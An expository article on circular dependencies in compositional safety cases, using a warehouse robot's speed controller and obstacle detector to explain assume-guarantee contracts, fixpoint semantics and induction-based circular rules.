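# Circular dependencies in compositional safety cases for multi-component AI systems

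## Safety cases, components and the assumptions between them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and, increasingly, systems that contain artificial intelligence. For a large system they usually write a compositional safety case, which combines separate arguments about the system's components, each of which makes assumptions about the other components. A circular dependency arises when these assumptions form a loop, as when the argument for one component relies on a second component and the argument for the second relies on the first. Some circular arguments are sound, but others allow the assembled system to be unsafe even though every component meets its certificate.

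### What a safety case contains

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that the plant met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under a widely cited definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, a safety case argues that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. An argument that a robot is safe in an empty warehouse at night therefore does not show that the same robot is safe in a shop.

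Kelly (2001) describes four elements of a conventional safety case in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, a University of York report that set out much of the method for splitting safety cases into parts. The objectives are the safety requirements, the evidence comes from analysis and testing, and the argument shows how the evidence relates to the requirements. The context is the set of conditions under which the argument applies, such as how long and how often the system will run.

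The method has critics. Habli and colleagues acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and accept that writing one can become a paper exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan identified this danger.

### Why large systems need several arguments

One reason to split a safety case is that no single organisation holds all the knowledge. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, gives the example of British rail travel, where infrastructure controllers, train operators and station operators each submit their own safety case. A train operator's case inevitably makes assumptions about the track.

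Suppliers of parts are in a similar position. A company that sells an operating system for safety-critical computers cannot argue that an aircraft is safe, since it does not know which aircraft will use its product. It can argue, for instance, that one program cannot interfere with another program's memory, and the aircraft maker can include that argument in a larger case. Many customers can reuse the same argument. Kelly describes a railway re-signalling scheme whose safety case refers to an existing case for a points machine at a certain type of junction. That case in turn refers to one for the machine itself.

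The other main reason to divide a safety case into modules is that systems change. Kelly's 2001 report dealt with integrated modular avionics, in which a shared set of computers runs many of an aircraft's functions and operators can change which computer runs which function. A separate safety case for every arrangement would cost far too much. If the argument is divided into modules with fixed boundaries, engineers can replace one module without changing the others, as long as the new module still supports the claims that the others rely on.

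Dividing a safety case brings hazards as well as savings, because safety belongs to the whole system and is not, in Kelly's words, a "sum of parts" property. One of the hazards he lists closely resembles circular dependency. Two teams working on separate sub-cases each assume that the other is dealing with some objective, and if nobody notices, the objective goes unaddressed.

Developers now divide the assurance of AI systems along the same lines. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument by Habli and colleagues is a plan for a whole-system AI safety case with four parts. The first covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and other values. The second covers the wider system, such as a vehicle with its backup equipment and human oversight. The third covers models trained for one purpose, such as a neural network that identifies pedestrians. The fourth covers general-purpose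 models, such as large language models, with their particular risks and guardrails. Habli and colleagues insist on including the wider system because a model's own merits establish little about whether the system is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vehicles and robots, arguing that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

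AI also makes it harder to keep the effects of changes local. Many applications run on a language model that an outside company maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company may update the model outside the system owner's control. A safety argument for another component that relied on the old model's behaviour then loses its support, even though nobody on the project changed it.

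### Contracts and the dependency graph

A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. The component provides the guarantee if its surroundings, including the outside world and all the other components, meet the assumption. If they don't, anything the component does is consistent with its contract. Kelly's report takes the idea from software engineering, where "rely" and "guarantee" conditions had long specified what an operation could depend on from the rest of a program and what it had to provide in return.

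To discharge an assumption is to show that it holds in the assembled system. An engineer can do this with direct evidence, for example by measuring the grip of the warehouse floor when a braking claim assumes a certain grip. The engineer can also point to another component's guarantee, but that guarantee has its own assumption, which someone must discharge in turn.

In a dependency graph, the nodes are claims or components, and an arrow runs from each node to what it relies on. A cycle is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way of drawing safety arguments, also points its arrows from a claim to its support. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024), a paper from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, reverses the arrows so that they run from premises to conclusion.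 Reversing every arrow preserves every cycle, so the choice of direction affects only how the diagrams are read.

The choice of nodes matters much more, because it can determine whether the graph has a cycle. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's worked example, a system relies on its component 3, component 3 relies on component 2, and component 2 relies on the system. This is a cycle if the nodes are components, but not if they are claims, because component 2 needs only an assumption from the system that the system already makes about its surroundings, and the chain of dependencies ends at that assumption.

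### A robot with two certificates

A warehouse robot might have a speed controller from one supplier and a learned obstacle detector from another. The detector is a neural network that reads camera images.

Claim K is that the detector reports every obstacle while the robot is still at least 2 m away from it. The supplier guarantees K on the assumption that the robot's speed is at most 2 m/s. At higher speeds the robot travels farther while the network processes its images, so it is closer to the obstacle when the report arrives.

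Claim S is that the controller keeps the speed at or below 2 m/s near obstacles. The supplier guarantees S on the assumption that the detector's reports arrive as early as K specifies, because the controller can slow down for an obstacle only after receiving a report of it.

The figure of 2 m comes from the brakes. A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With braking at 1 m/s², that is 2 m from a speed of 2 m/s and 8 m from 4 m/s, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance. If K and S both hold and the robot brakes at the moment of the report, it stops just short of the obstacle. (A real design would add a margin.)

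Each claim serves to discharge the assumption behind the other, so the dependency graph has two nodes and two arrows:

```
K: reports at 2 m or more  ---- relies on --->  S: speed at most 2 m/s
K: reports at 2 m or more  <--- relies on ----  S: speed at most 2 m/s
```

Both components pass their own certification. The detector's supplier moves the camera past thousands of obstacles at speeds up to 2 m/s, and the detector reports every one in time. The controller's supplier runs the software in a simulator that reports each obstacle at 2 m or more, and the speed near obstacles never exceeds the limit. Each certificate is true as a statement of the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", but neither test included the other supplier's real component.

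*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a simulated warehouse robot has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception component estimates the distance to the worker to within 0.30 m, but only while the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second with a person in view, because at faster turns the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up. The controller sets the turning rate, and it relies on perception to locate the worker.

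The experiment also shows how ordinary testing can miss a broken assumption. Another component, which estimates the robot's position, is guaranteed to be accurate at rest only if the robot turned at no more than 1.0 radian per second in the two seconds before it stopped. Damera and colleagues tried a controller that turned at 1.2 radians per second. It passed every test against idealised stand-ins for the other components, because an idealised position estimator stays accurate however fast the robot turns. With the real components, all nine runs ended with the robot 0.26 m from the dock while the position estimate showed it as docked.

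Their robot is the easier case in one respect, because its turning limits apply to the controller's own commands. A controller can respect those limits whatever perception reports, and an engineer can check this without the other components. Claim S cannot be checked this way, because the controller relies on the detector's reports to keep its speed down near obstacles.

### How a modular safety case records reliance

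Engineers who write modular safety cases have an established way of recording such dependencies. Kelly defined an interface for each module of argument, much as programmers do for software modules. It lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it presents and the context it defines. It also lists the claims that still need support from a module not yet identified, and any claims, evidence or context the module uses from other named modules. The interface must include all context, however deep in the argument it sits. Kelly blames hidden assumptions about context for unsafe reuse of components, and gives the Ariane V rocket as his example.

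For the robot, the main entries would look like this:

| Interface entry | Detector module | Controller module |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | K: reports at 2 m or more | S: speed at most 2 m/s near obstacles |
| Evidence presented | Camera tests at up to 2 m/s | Simulator runs with reports at 2 m or more |
| Context defined | Types of obstacle, lighting | Braking at 1 m/s², floor surface |
| Claim borrowed from elsewhere | S, from the controller module | K, from the detector module |

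To join two modules, an engineer matches the claims each one needs with the claims the other supports, checks that their evidence and context agree, and confirms that every cross-reference points to something that exists. The engineer then records the match in a table listing each claim, the module that requires it and the module that supplies it. Kelly also calls this table a contract, although it records an agreement between modules rather than pairing an assumption with a guarantee. The table is mainly useful later, when somebody replaces a module and needs to know which claims the replacement must still support.

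Kelly's procedure looks for matches in both directions, which he concedes may seem strange. He argues that two modules can support each other without circularity, because the references may go to separate legs of the argument inside each module. Suppose the controller module relied on the detector module for K, and the detector module relied on the controller module only for a claim about the power supply, which the controller module supports with its own measurements. The modules would then rely on each other without any circular dependence between their claims. The robot's argument is circular because K and S each depend on the other.

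GSN represents these arguments as diagrams. The notation began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is its current definition. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. If a claim's support lies in another module, an "away goal" symbol repeats the claim word for word and names the module that contains the argument for it. S would appear as an away goal beneath K in the detector module's diagram, and K as an away goal beneath S in the controller module's. The standard allows two modules to support each other if the combined argument is not circular, but each diagram on its own is a tree, so a reviewer who sees only one cannot tell whether that condition is met.

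The DNV approach puts the same reliance into separate modules. McGeorge and Glomsrud write one module for each component, arguing from its assumptions to its guarantee, and one for each link between components, arguing that one side's guarantee satisfies the other side's assumptions. Specialists in, say, machine vision can then write the detector's module without knowing anything about the controller, and a change to one component need not require changing the argument for its neighbour.

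The robot would need four modules, two for the components and two for the links. The controller limits the speed only "near obstacles", whereas the detector assumes a speed of at most 2 m/s everywhere, so the link from S to the detector's assumption holds only if "near" covers every place where the detector still has to make a report. With that reading, both links hold. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud, teams can develop and verify such modules independently, and the complete set is enough to justify confidence in what the system guarantees. For the robot, even if all four modules are complete and correct, all the evidence for K in the file will rest on S, and all the evidence for S will rest on K.

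## Why claims that support each other may all be false

### The form of the argument

Written out as an argument, the warehouse robot's safety case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If S, then K: as long as the robot keeps to 2 m/s near obstacles, the detector reports every obstacle from at least 2 m away.
2. If K, then S: as long as the reports arrive that early, the controller keeps the robot to 2 m/s near obstacles.
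3. Therefore S and K are both true.

The suppliers' tests support both premises, but the conclusion does not follow. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives four cases:

| S | K | If S, then K | If K, then S | Both premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | false | no |
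| false | false | true | true | yes |

The premises exclude the two middle rows, where one claim holds without the other. They establish only that S and K are either both true or both false.

The last row describes an unsafe robot. Suppose the detector first sees a parked trolley from 3 m away and takes half a second to process the images. At 2 m/s the robot covers 1 m in that time, so the report arrives when the trolley is 2 m away, as K requires. At 4 m/s the robot covers 2 m, so the report arrives when the trolley is only 1 m away. The robot has not slowed down by then, because the controller had no report to act on. Braking at 1 m/s² from that point, it hits the trolley at about 3.7 m/s. Both certificates are still correct, because each is conditional and neither condition held.

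In a modular safety case the error is harder to see, because every step is valid. The detector's module takes S as a premise, adds "if S, then K" and derives K. The controller's module takes K as a premise, adds "if K, then S" and derives S. Both steps use modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and "if A, then B". Begging the question (assuming the conclusion among the premises) is valid reasoning, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a check for validity will not detect it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, recommends that deductive steps use only modus ponens and the rule that joins claims with "and", but warns that the resulting argument can still be circular.

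Circularity is surprisingly hard to define in general. In *Is Validity Circular?*, Fulmer (2024) discusses a worry, dating back to John Stuart Mill, that all valid arguments are circular by the definition of validity. Fulmer finds that the definitions of "valid argument" and "premise circular argument" are hard to keep apart. A safety engineer can ask the narrower question of whether a claim appears among the grounds that the safety case offers for it. The engineer can answer this from the record of what relies on what, which a truth table does not contain.

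### Least and greatest solutions

The two certificates can also serve as rules for accepting claims: accept K if you accept S, and accept S if you accept K. A solution is a set containing exactly the claims that are supported by evidence or by other claims in the set. For S and K alone, there are two solutions, one containing both claims and one containing neither.

Claim B is that the brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s², which engineers have measured on the warehouse floor. Claim T, that the robot stops before it touches an obstacle, relies on S, K and B together.

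We find the least solution by starting with no accepted claims and repeatedly adding those whose support is already complete. We can add B because the measurement supports it. S and K each require the other, so we can add neither, and we can't add T because it requires both. The least solution therefore contains only B.

The greatest solution accepts every claim that nothing rules out. We find it by starting with all four claims and removing any that has lost its support. S and K support each other, a measurement supports B, and all three claims support T. This removes no claims, so the greatest solution contains all four, including the one that matters to the people in the warehouse.

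A logic program is a list of such rules, so designers of logic programming languages have had to choose between the two readings. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* gives the example of a program with two rules, "p if q" and "q if p". It classes p and q as unfounded, and therefore false, because the only rule for each depends on the other. *Loop Formulas for Description Logic Programs* (2010) also treats "self-supporting" loops as a defect of some earlier systems and defines a semantics without them.

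The greatest reading also has legitimate uses. For example, an endless list of numbers consists of a number followed by another endless list of numbers, so there is no smallest list to start building from. *Structural Resolution* (2015) describes a program called CoLP that handles such objects by reporting success whenever a proof returns to a goal it has already encountered. When asked for an endless list, it returns a zero followed by the list itself. CoLP also reports success on an example program that never produces an endless object.

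A safety case needs the least reading because it has to rest on evidence, and the greatest reading accepts S and K with no evidence beyond the two conditional certificates. Those certificates support the opposite conclusion equally well. "If S, then K" is equivalent to "if K is false, then S is false", and "if K, then S" is equivalent to "if S is false, then K is false". An engineer who listed the claims "the robot goes too fast" and "the reports come too late" would therefore find that each supports the other, and the greatest reading would accept both. The least reading is also safer, since rejecting a true claim usually means running another test, whereas accepting a false one can injure somebody.

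Some software for checking safety cases builds up from evidence in this way. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents a tool that translates arguments into rules and evidence into facts, then tests whether the top claim follows. The tool uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming whose standard semantics rejects claims that rest only on each other. Its developers tried it on a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot.

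The least solution grows as soon as independent evidence arrives. Suppose the engineers fit a mechanical governor that holds the robot to 2 m/s whatever the detector reports, and then test it. The test brings in S, S brings in K, and the three claims S, K and B bring in T. The arrows between S and K still form a cycle in the dependency graph, but the argument no longer needs the arrow from S to K. (Some circular arguments are sound without any such addition, because each claim relies on the other only at earlier moments.)

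### Feedback, common causes and agreement

The robot's speed affects how early the reports arrive, and the reports affect the speed. This is a physical feedback loop, which almost every control system has, and it does not make the safety argument circular. With the governor fitted, the robot still slows down when it receives a report, but the argument now runs in one direction, from the governor test to S and from S to K.

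Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* describes a general rule of this one-directional kind. The engineer proves that the first component guarantees some intermediate property, and then that the second component achieves the goal if that property holds. The rule works even if the components send messages back and forth. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that such a property always exists whenever the system meets the goal, although it may amount to a complete description of the first component.

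Circular support can also occur without any feedback. Suppose a brake test report takes the condition of the brake pads from the maintenance log, and the maintenance log takes it from the brake test report. Neither document affects how the robot moves, but each is the other's only support for the claim that the pads are in good condition.

A common cause of failure is a different problem from circular support. If one battery powers both the camera and the brakes, a drop in voltage can delay the reports and weaken the braking at the same time. In the dependency graph, the claims about the camera and the brakes each have an arrow to a claim about the battery, and no arrow returns. The danger is treating the failures as independent. Suppose that each component fails in one hour out of 1,000. Independent failures would coincide in one hour out of a million. If the battery causes half of each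 component's failures, both fail together about once in 2,000 hours, or 500 times as often. A second battery would solve this problem, but it would not fix an argument in which S and K are each other's only support.

Agreement between independent findings can look circular because people say that the findings "support each other". Suppose that the robot's wheel sensors and a laser on the warehouse wall both show speeds below 2 m/s. Each measurement supports S, and neither relies on the other, so the graph has two arrows from S to separate pieces of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a formula for what a second finding E₂ adds to a first finding E₁ in support of a claim C:

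P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is largest when the second finding would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim is also true. The laser reading largely meets this condition, because if the wheel sensors were miscalibrated and the robot was too fast, the laser would probably show it. A second reading from the same wheel sensors would repeat the error, so it would add almost no evidence.

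### Circular argument as a fallacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) adapts five general catalogues of fallacies for safety engineers without training in logic, and lists 33 fallacies in eight groups.

One of the groups, circular reasoning, has two entries. A circular argument restates its claim as a premise, and a circular definition gives a key term a meaning that makes the claim trivially true. The robot's safety case would contain a circular definition if it defined an obstacle as "an object that the detector reports from at least 2 m away", because K would then be true of any detector, even a broken one.

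Authors disagree about whether circular argument is a formal fallacy. Greenwell and colleagues left formal fallacies out of their list, reasoning that a machine can check a purely deductive argument, but they kept circular argument. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, counts begging the question among the formal fallacies, meaning flaws that remain visible when meaningless symbols replace all the names in the argument. The GSN standard takes a similar view. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's four-stage review procedure, in which reviewers look for circular arguments in the second stage, when they check the argument's structure, and judge whether the premises are convincing only in the last.

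If circularity is structural, software should be able to find it, but only where somebody has written the dependencies down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a checklist for AI developers with an example of a hidden circle, in which a developer cites an evaluation to show that an AI system lacks some ability, but the people who designed the evaluation had assumed that AI systems lack it. A diagram would show the evaluation as ordinary evidence at the end of a branch, with no arrow back to the claim.

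Circular arguments are harder to spot in real safety cases than in textbook examples. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates "arguing in a circle" with the statement that a drone's battery won't fail if it works correctly, which few engineers would accept. The robot's circle passes through two modules from two suppliers, and a real one may be much longer. Yu and colleagues cite the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

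### How often reviewers find it

Nobody has reliable figures for how often real safety cases contain circular arguments. The most direct evidence comes from Greenwell and colleagues, two of whom read three published safety cases. These covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the management of European airspace as a whole. The two reviewers' final tallies contain 45 fallacies, none of them circular arguments. The most common fallacy, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that were irrelevant to the claim.

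They did find two instances of a related error, the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a system has a property because its parts have it. The airspace safety case concluded that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The argument for the warehouse robot does consider how its parts interact, since each certificate lists the conditions the other component must meet. It fails because nothing outside the pair ensures that either component's conditions are met.

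The absence of circular arguments from the tally is weak evidence that they are rare. Even if half of all safety cases contained one, there would be a one in eight chance that three cases chosen at random contained none. For the two airspace cases, the reviewers read only the parts in graphical notation, nine pages in one and two in the other, and so few pages are unlikely to contain a long circular argument. The reviewers also found mostly different fallacies in the case about vertical distance, where one found 15 and the other 18, with only four in common.

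Graydon points out that none of the kinds of fallacy Greenwell and colleagues found is strictly formal, and that nobody had measured how well people spot formal fallacies. Graydon proposes an experiment in which volunteers review the same argument, some looking for both formal and informal fallacies and others only for informal ones. The researchers would record how long the volunteers took and the formal fallacies they missed.

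Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers instead. Four models, all released in early 2025 or before, produced 960 reviews of four safety cases. They did best on the structural stage of the review, which includes checking for circular arguments. Even there, they reliably found only about half of the elements with duplicate labels, and they sometimes referred to elements that did not exist. A dependency that runs through several modules is harder to find than a repeated label, so models of that generation would probably have missed many circular dependencies.

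### The coherentist objection

Coherentism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Its rival, foundationalism, requires chains of reasons to end in something basic. A coherentist might object that S and K fit together very well, and that this should give them some justification. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that not all circularity is bad. Dictionaries are useful even though they define words with other words, in chains that eventually return to where they started. But Boudry adds that a dictionary is not really an argument, whereas a safety case is.

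A short calculation shows how far the objection is right. Suppose that, before seeing either certificate, an engineer gives S and K the same probability *p* and treats them as independent. The certificates then exclude the two mixed rows of the truth table. The remaining rows had probabilities of *p*² (both true) and (1 − *p*)² (both false), so the probability that both claims are true becomes

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

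If *p* was 0.9, the result is about 0.99, so mutual support has raised the engineer's confidence in each claim. If *p* was 0.5, the confidence stays at 0.5, and if *p* was 0.3, it falls to about 0.16. Mutual support strengthens whatever opinion the engineer already held, including an unfavourable one.

The objection therefore needs some credibility from outside the circle. The suppliers' tests cannot provide it, because their results are already in the premises. The detector's tests, for example, give no information about how fast the robot will travel. Similarly, two witnesses who name the same culprit are convincing if each saw something, but not if each is only repeating the other.

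Once one claim in the circle has such credibility, it can lend support to the others. A month of speed measurements from cameras in the warehouse ceiling would be independent evidence for S and, through the detector's certificate, would also support K for the obstacles present that month. A log that starts recording only when the detector reports an obstacle would not be independent evidence, because if a report came late, the log would omit the seconds in which the robot was approaching the obstacle too fast.

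## Circular arguments that are sound: induction over time

### Two rules for combining contracts

The warehouse robot with the mechanical governor follows what people who verify programs call the acyclic assume-guarantee rule, in which only one component makes an assumption about the other:

1. Component A guarantees P.
2. Component B guarantees Q, provided that P holds.
3. Therefore A and B together guarantee P and Q.

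Here A is the governor, B is the detector, P is S, and Q is K. The conclusion follows from the premises by ordinary logic.

The circular assume-guarantee rule adds an assumption to the first premise:

1. Component A guarantees P, provided that Q holds.
2. Component B guarantees Q, provided that P holds.
3. Therefore A and B together guarantee P and Q.

In this plain form the rule is unsound. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives a short counterexample. Let A and B be components that can do anything, and let P and Q be the same property. Any component guarantees P if P holds, so both premises are true, but A and B together do not guarantee P.

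*A Logical View of Composition* calls the reasoning behind the plain rule "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", but adds that the rule is sound for safety properties under some further conditions. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step. K and S are both safety properties, because a late report or excessive speed occurs at a particular moment. We can therefore ask which claim fails first.

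### Which claim fails first

Each step t of the robot's run lasts a tenth of a second. K(t) is the claim that, at step t, the detector has already reported every obstacle less than 2 m ahead. S(t) is the claim that, at step t, the robot is moving at no more than 2 m/s if an obstacle is at most 3 m ahead. The detector first senses an obstacle at 3 m.

The suppliers' certificates cover whole runs, and the collision with the parked trolley is consistent with both. In that run, the robot violates S first, when it comes within 3 m of the trolley at 4 m/s. It violates K a quarter of a second later, when it passes the 2 m mark and no report has arrived. The controller's certificate is true of this run only because the report was late, even though the robot was already going too fast before the report became late.

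Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, rule this out by defining contracts so that the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption: for every n ≥ 0, if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee holds for the first n + 1. They had earlier used the plain "if … then" form but replaced it because a component could break its guarantee first and still satisfy that form, as long as its surroundings broke the assumption later.

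They also argue that the stricter definition has no disadvantage. A component could take advantage of the looser form only by predicting that its surroundings will misbehave, which it cannot do because it does not control them. The robot does not fit this argument well. Its controller influences the detector, since excessive speed makes the report late, so the controller does not need to predict anything.

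With the stricter definition, the certificates become:

- If S held at every step before t, then K(t) holds.
- If K held at every step before t, then S(t) holds.

The controller in the trolley accident does not meet its new certificate. A controller that meets it might keep to 2 m/s on unfamiliar floor and go faster only on a stretch of aisle that the robot has already crossed without receiving a report, slowing down again before the last 3 m. If K held during that earlier crossing, there was no obstacle on the stretch at the time, but the engineers also need evidence that nobody parks anything there afterwards. This controller relies only on past reports, and the detector relies only on past speeds because the robot's position at step t results from its speeds at earlier steps.

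### The proof

The base case is step 0. The robot is at rest, so S(0) is true. It stays at rest until the detector has processed its first images, and an engineer checks that the detector has reported every obstacle within 3 m, so K(0) is also true.

For the induction step, take any later step t and suppose that K and S held at every step before it. The detector's certificate then gives K(t), and the controller's certificate gives S(t). By induction from step 0, both claims hold at every step of the run.

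The same proof can start from a failure. Suppose K or S fails at some point, and consider the first step at which either does. Both claims held at every earlier step, so the certificates imply that both hold at this one too, which is a contradiction. The truth table for the original certificates allowed K and S to be false together. That is still logically possible at any single step, but it can never happen to a robot that starts with both claims true.

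The base case, S(0), is easy to overlook. If a worker drives the robot by hand at 4 m/s and switches it to automatic control 3 m from a trolley, S(0) is false and the certificates imply nothing about later steps. If the detector's software restarts mid-run, the induction must restart too, with a new check of the base case. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018) describes the same gap in a specification for communication between rescue robots. A naive specification requires each robot to follow the protocol only when the other does, so if neither does at the start, it permits any behaviour.

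The proof also requires both certificates to hold at every step, and an hour of driving contains 36,000 steps. Certificates that are only very likely to hold require a different kind of rule.

### Dependence within a single step

The induction works because each claim relies on the other only at earlier steps. It still works if one of the two claims also relies on the other at the same step, but not if both do:

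| K(t) relies on | S(t) relies on | Does the proof work? |
|---|---|---|
| S before step t | K before step t | Yes |
| S up to and including step t | K before step t | Yes, by proving S(t) first and then K(t) |
| S up to and including step t | K up to and including step t | No |

In the last row, knowing that both claims held at every step before t leaves two conditionals, "if S(t), then K(t)" and "if K(t), then S(t)". These are the premises of the original fallacy. They allow both claims to fail together at step t, so neither has to fail first.

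The length of a step can affect which row applies. If the engineers recorded the robot's state only once a second, a robot moving at 4 m/s could come within 3 m of the trolley and pass the 2 m mark between two records. K and S would then appear to fail at the same time. The steps have to be short enough that one component takes at least one step to affect the other.

The dependency graph shows the difference if it has a separate node for each claim at each step. In the first two rows of the table, every chain of arrows ends at step 0, so the relation is well-founded. The cycle between K and S appeared only because each claim had a single node covering all steps. In the last row, K(t) and S(t) still depend on each other.

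Routers in a computer network tell their neighbours which routes they know, and each router picks the best route on offer. In *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues (2023) wanted to verify large networks one router at a time. Some earlier tools ignored time and examined only the stable state, in which no router has reason to change its choice. When applied to one router at a time, this kind of check can accept false descriptions of a network.

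In their example, a real route with a preference score of 100 reaches a router called v. A user states that v and its neighbour d both hold routes with a score of 200, but no such routes exist. The check for v passes because v would prefer the route that d supposedly offers. The check for d also passes, because d could have got its route from v. The user would wrongly conclude that the real route never reaches a third router beyond d.

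Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues fixed this by having users state which routes each router may hold at each time. Neither v nor d has a route at time 0, so the false description fails immediately. If the user changes it to "no route, or a route with a score of 200", the new description fails at time 1, when the genuine route arrives at v. Their tool, Timepiece, verified a network of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes, whereas checking the whole network at once timed out after two hours on 80 routers. They also considered checking the routers in a fixed order, with each check using only the routers already verified. This method is sound, but routes in real networks travel in several directions at once, so there may be no suitable order.

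### Four versions of the rule

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, studied processes that communicate only by sending messages. They specified each process with a pair of assertions, analogous to the conditions that hold before and after an ordinary program runs. For safety properties, the rules in Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, use induction on the number of messages sent, so each message counts as a step. A message has only one sender, so two processes cannot both break their guarantees by sending the same message. The rules do not cover processes that affect each other in any other way, for example through shared memory.

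Abadi and Lamport let components read each other's variables, as long as only one component may change each variable. In the simplest version of their model, no step changes the outputs of two components, so no step can make both an assumption and a guarantee false. They call such a pair orthogonal. If a guarantee holds for as long as an orthogonal assumption does, it automatically holds for one step longer. If the model allows simultaneous changes, the engineer has to prove the extra step directly. The assumptions also have to be safety properties in practice.

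They illustrate the rule with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only *a*, subtracting *b* from it whenever *a* is larger, and the other does the same for *b*. In a more detailed design, the first process copies *b* into its own memory before subtracting, which is correct only if *b* stays the same in the meantime. If the second process is correct, *b* does stay the same, because that process changes *b* only when *b* is larger. The second process relies on the first in the same way, yet the proof is sound.

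Hardware needs a more permissive rule, because the output of a logic gate depends on its inputs within the same clock cycle. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) calls each step a "round" and allows a component to wait for another component's new value before computing its own. These waiting relations must not form a cycle, so the components can always complete the round in some order. The induction then runs over the rounds and, within each round, over the components in that order.

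The test for cycles checks only the design, not the values that occur when it runs, so it can be too strict. Alur and Henzinger give the example of two latches (memory circuits) connected in a loop. Their control signals are always opposite, so only one latch passes data straight through in any round, and no actual circular dependency arises. The test still rejects the design, so the engineer has to model each clock cycle as several rounds.

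Alur and Henzinger also require components to be non-blocking, meaning they can always continue, whatever their inputs. Without this condition, one component's specification could hide another component's faults. Suppose the controller's specification had no next step after a late report. An engineer who checked the detector against this specification would never find a run that continued after a late report, however bad the detector was.

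McMillan's rule of 1999, as Namjoshi and Trefler present it, starts with a list of properties and an order in which every descending chain ends. To prove a property at step t, an engineer may assume any property on the list at earlier steps, but may assume only properties lower in the order at step t itself. To see why this is sound, suppose some property fails, and take the first step at which one does. Of the properties that fail at that step, choose one with no other failing property below it. Its proof assumed only properties that held, so it cannot have failed. The components all run in step, and each proof must leave out at least one of them, since otherwise it would be a proof about the whole system. McMillan used this style of reasoning to verify a design based on Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. AGREE, a tool for checking contracts,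 also relies on an order of components.

In *Foundations for Circular Compositional Reasoning*, Viswanathan and Viswanathan prove a single circular rule for properties defined as least or greatest solutions, and show that several of these earlier rules are special cases of it.

### Why the rule fails for liveness

A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later.

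Suppose one robot occupies a warehouse's lift and another the charging bay. Each robot's contract requires it to leave eventually if the other does. If neither ever leaves, neither has broken its contract, because the condition for leaving was never met. Yet the plain circular rule implies that both eventually leave.

Abadi and Lamport show the contrast with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. The first process keeps *c* at 0 as long as *d* is 0, and the second keeps *d* at 0 as long as *c* is 0. We can correctly conclude from the circular rule that both variables are always 0. The first process also ensures that *c* eventually equals 1 if *d* does, and the second ensures that *d* eventually equals 1 if *c* does. If we applied the circular rule to these properties, we would wrongly conclude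 that both variables eventually equal 1, when they in fact stay at 0.

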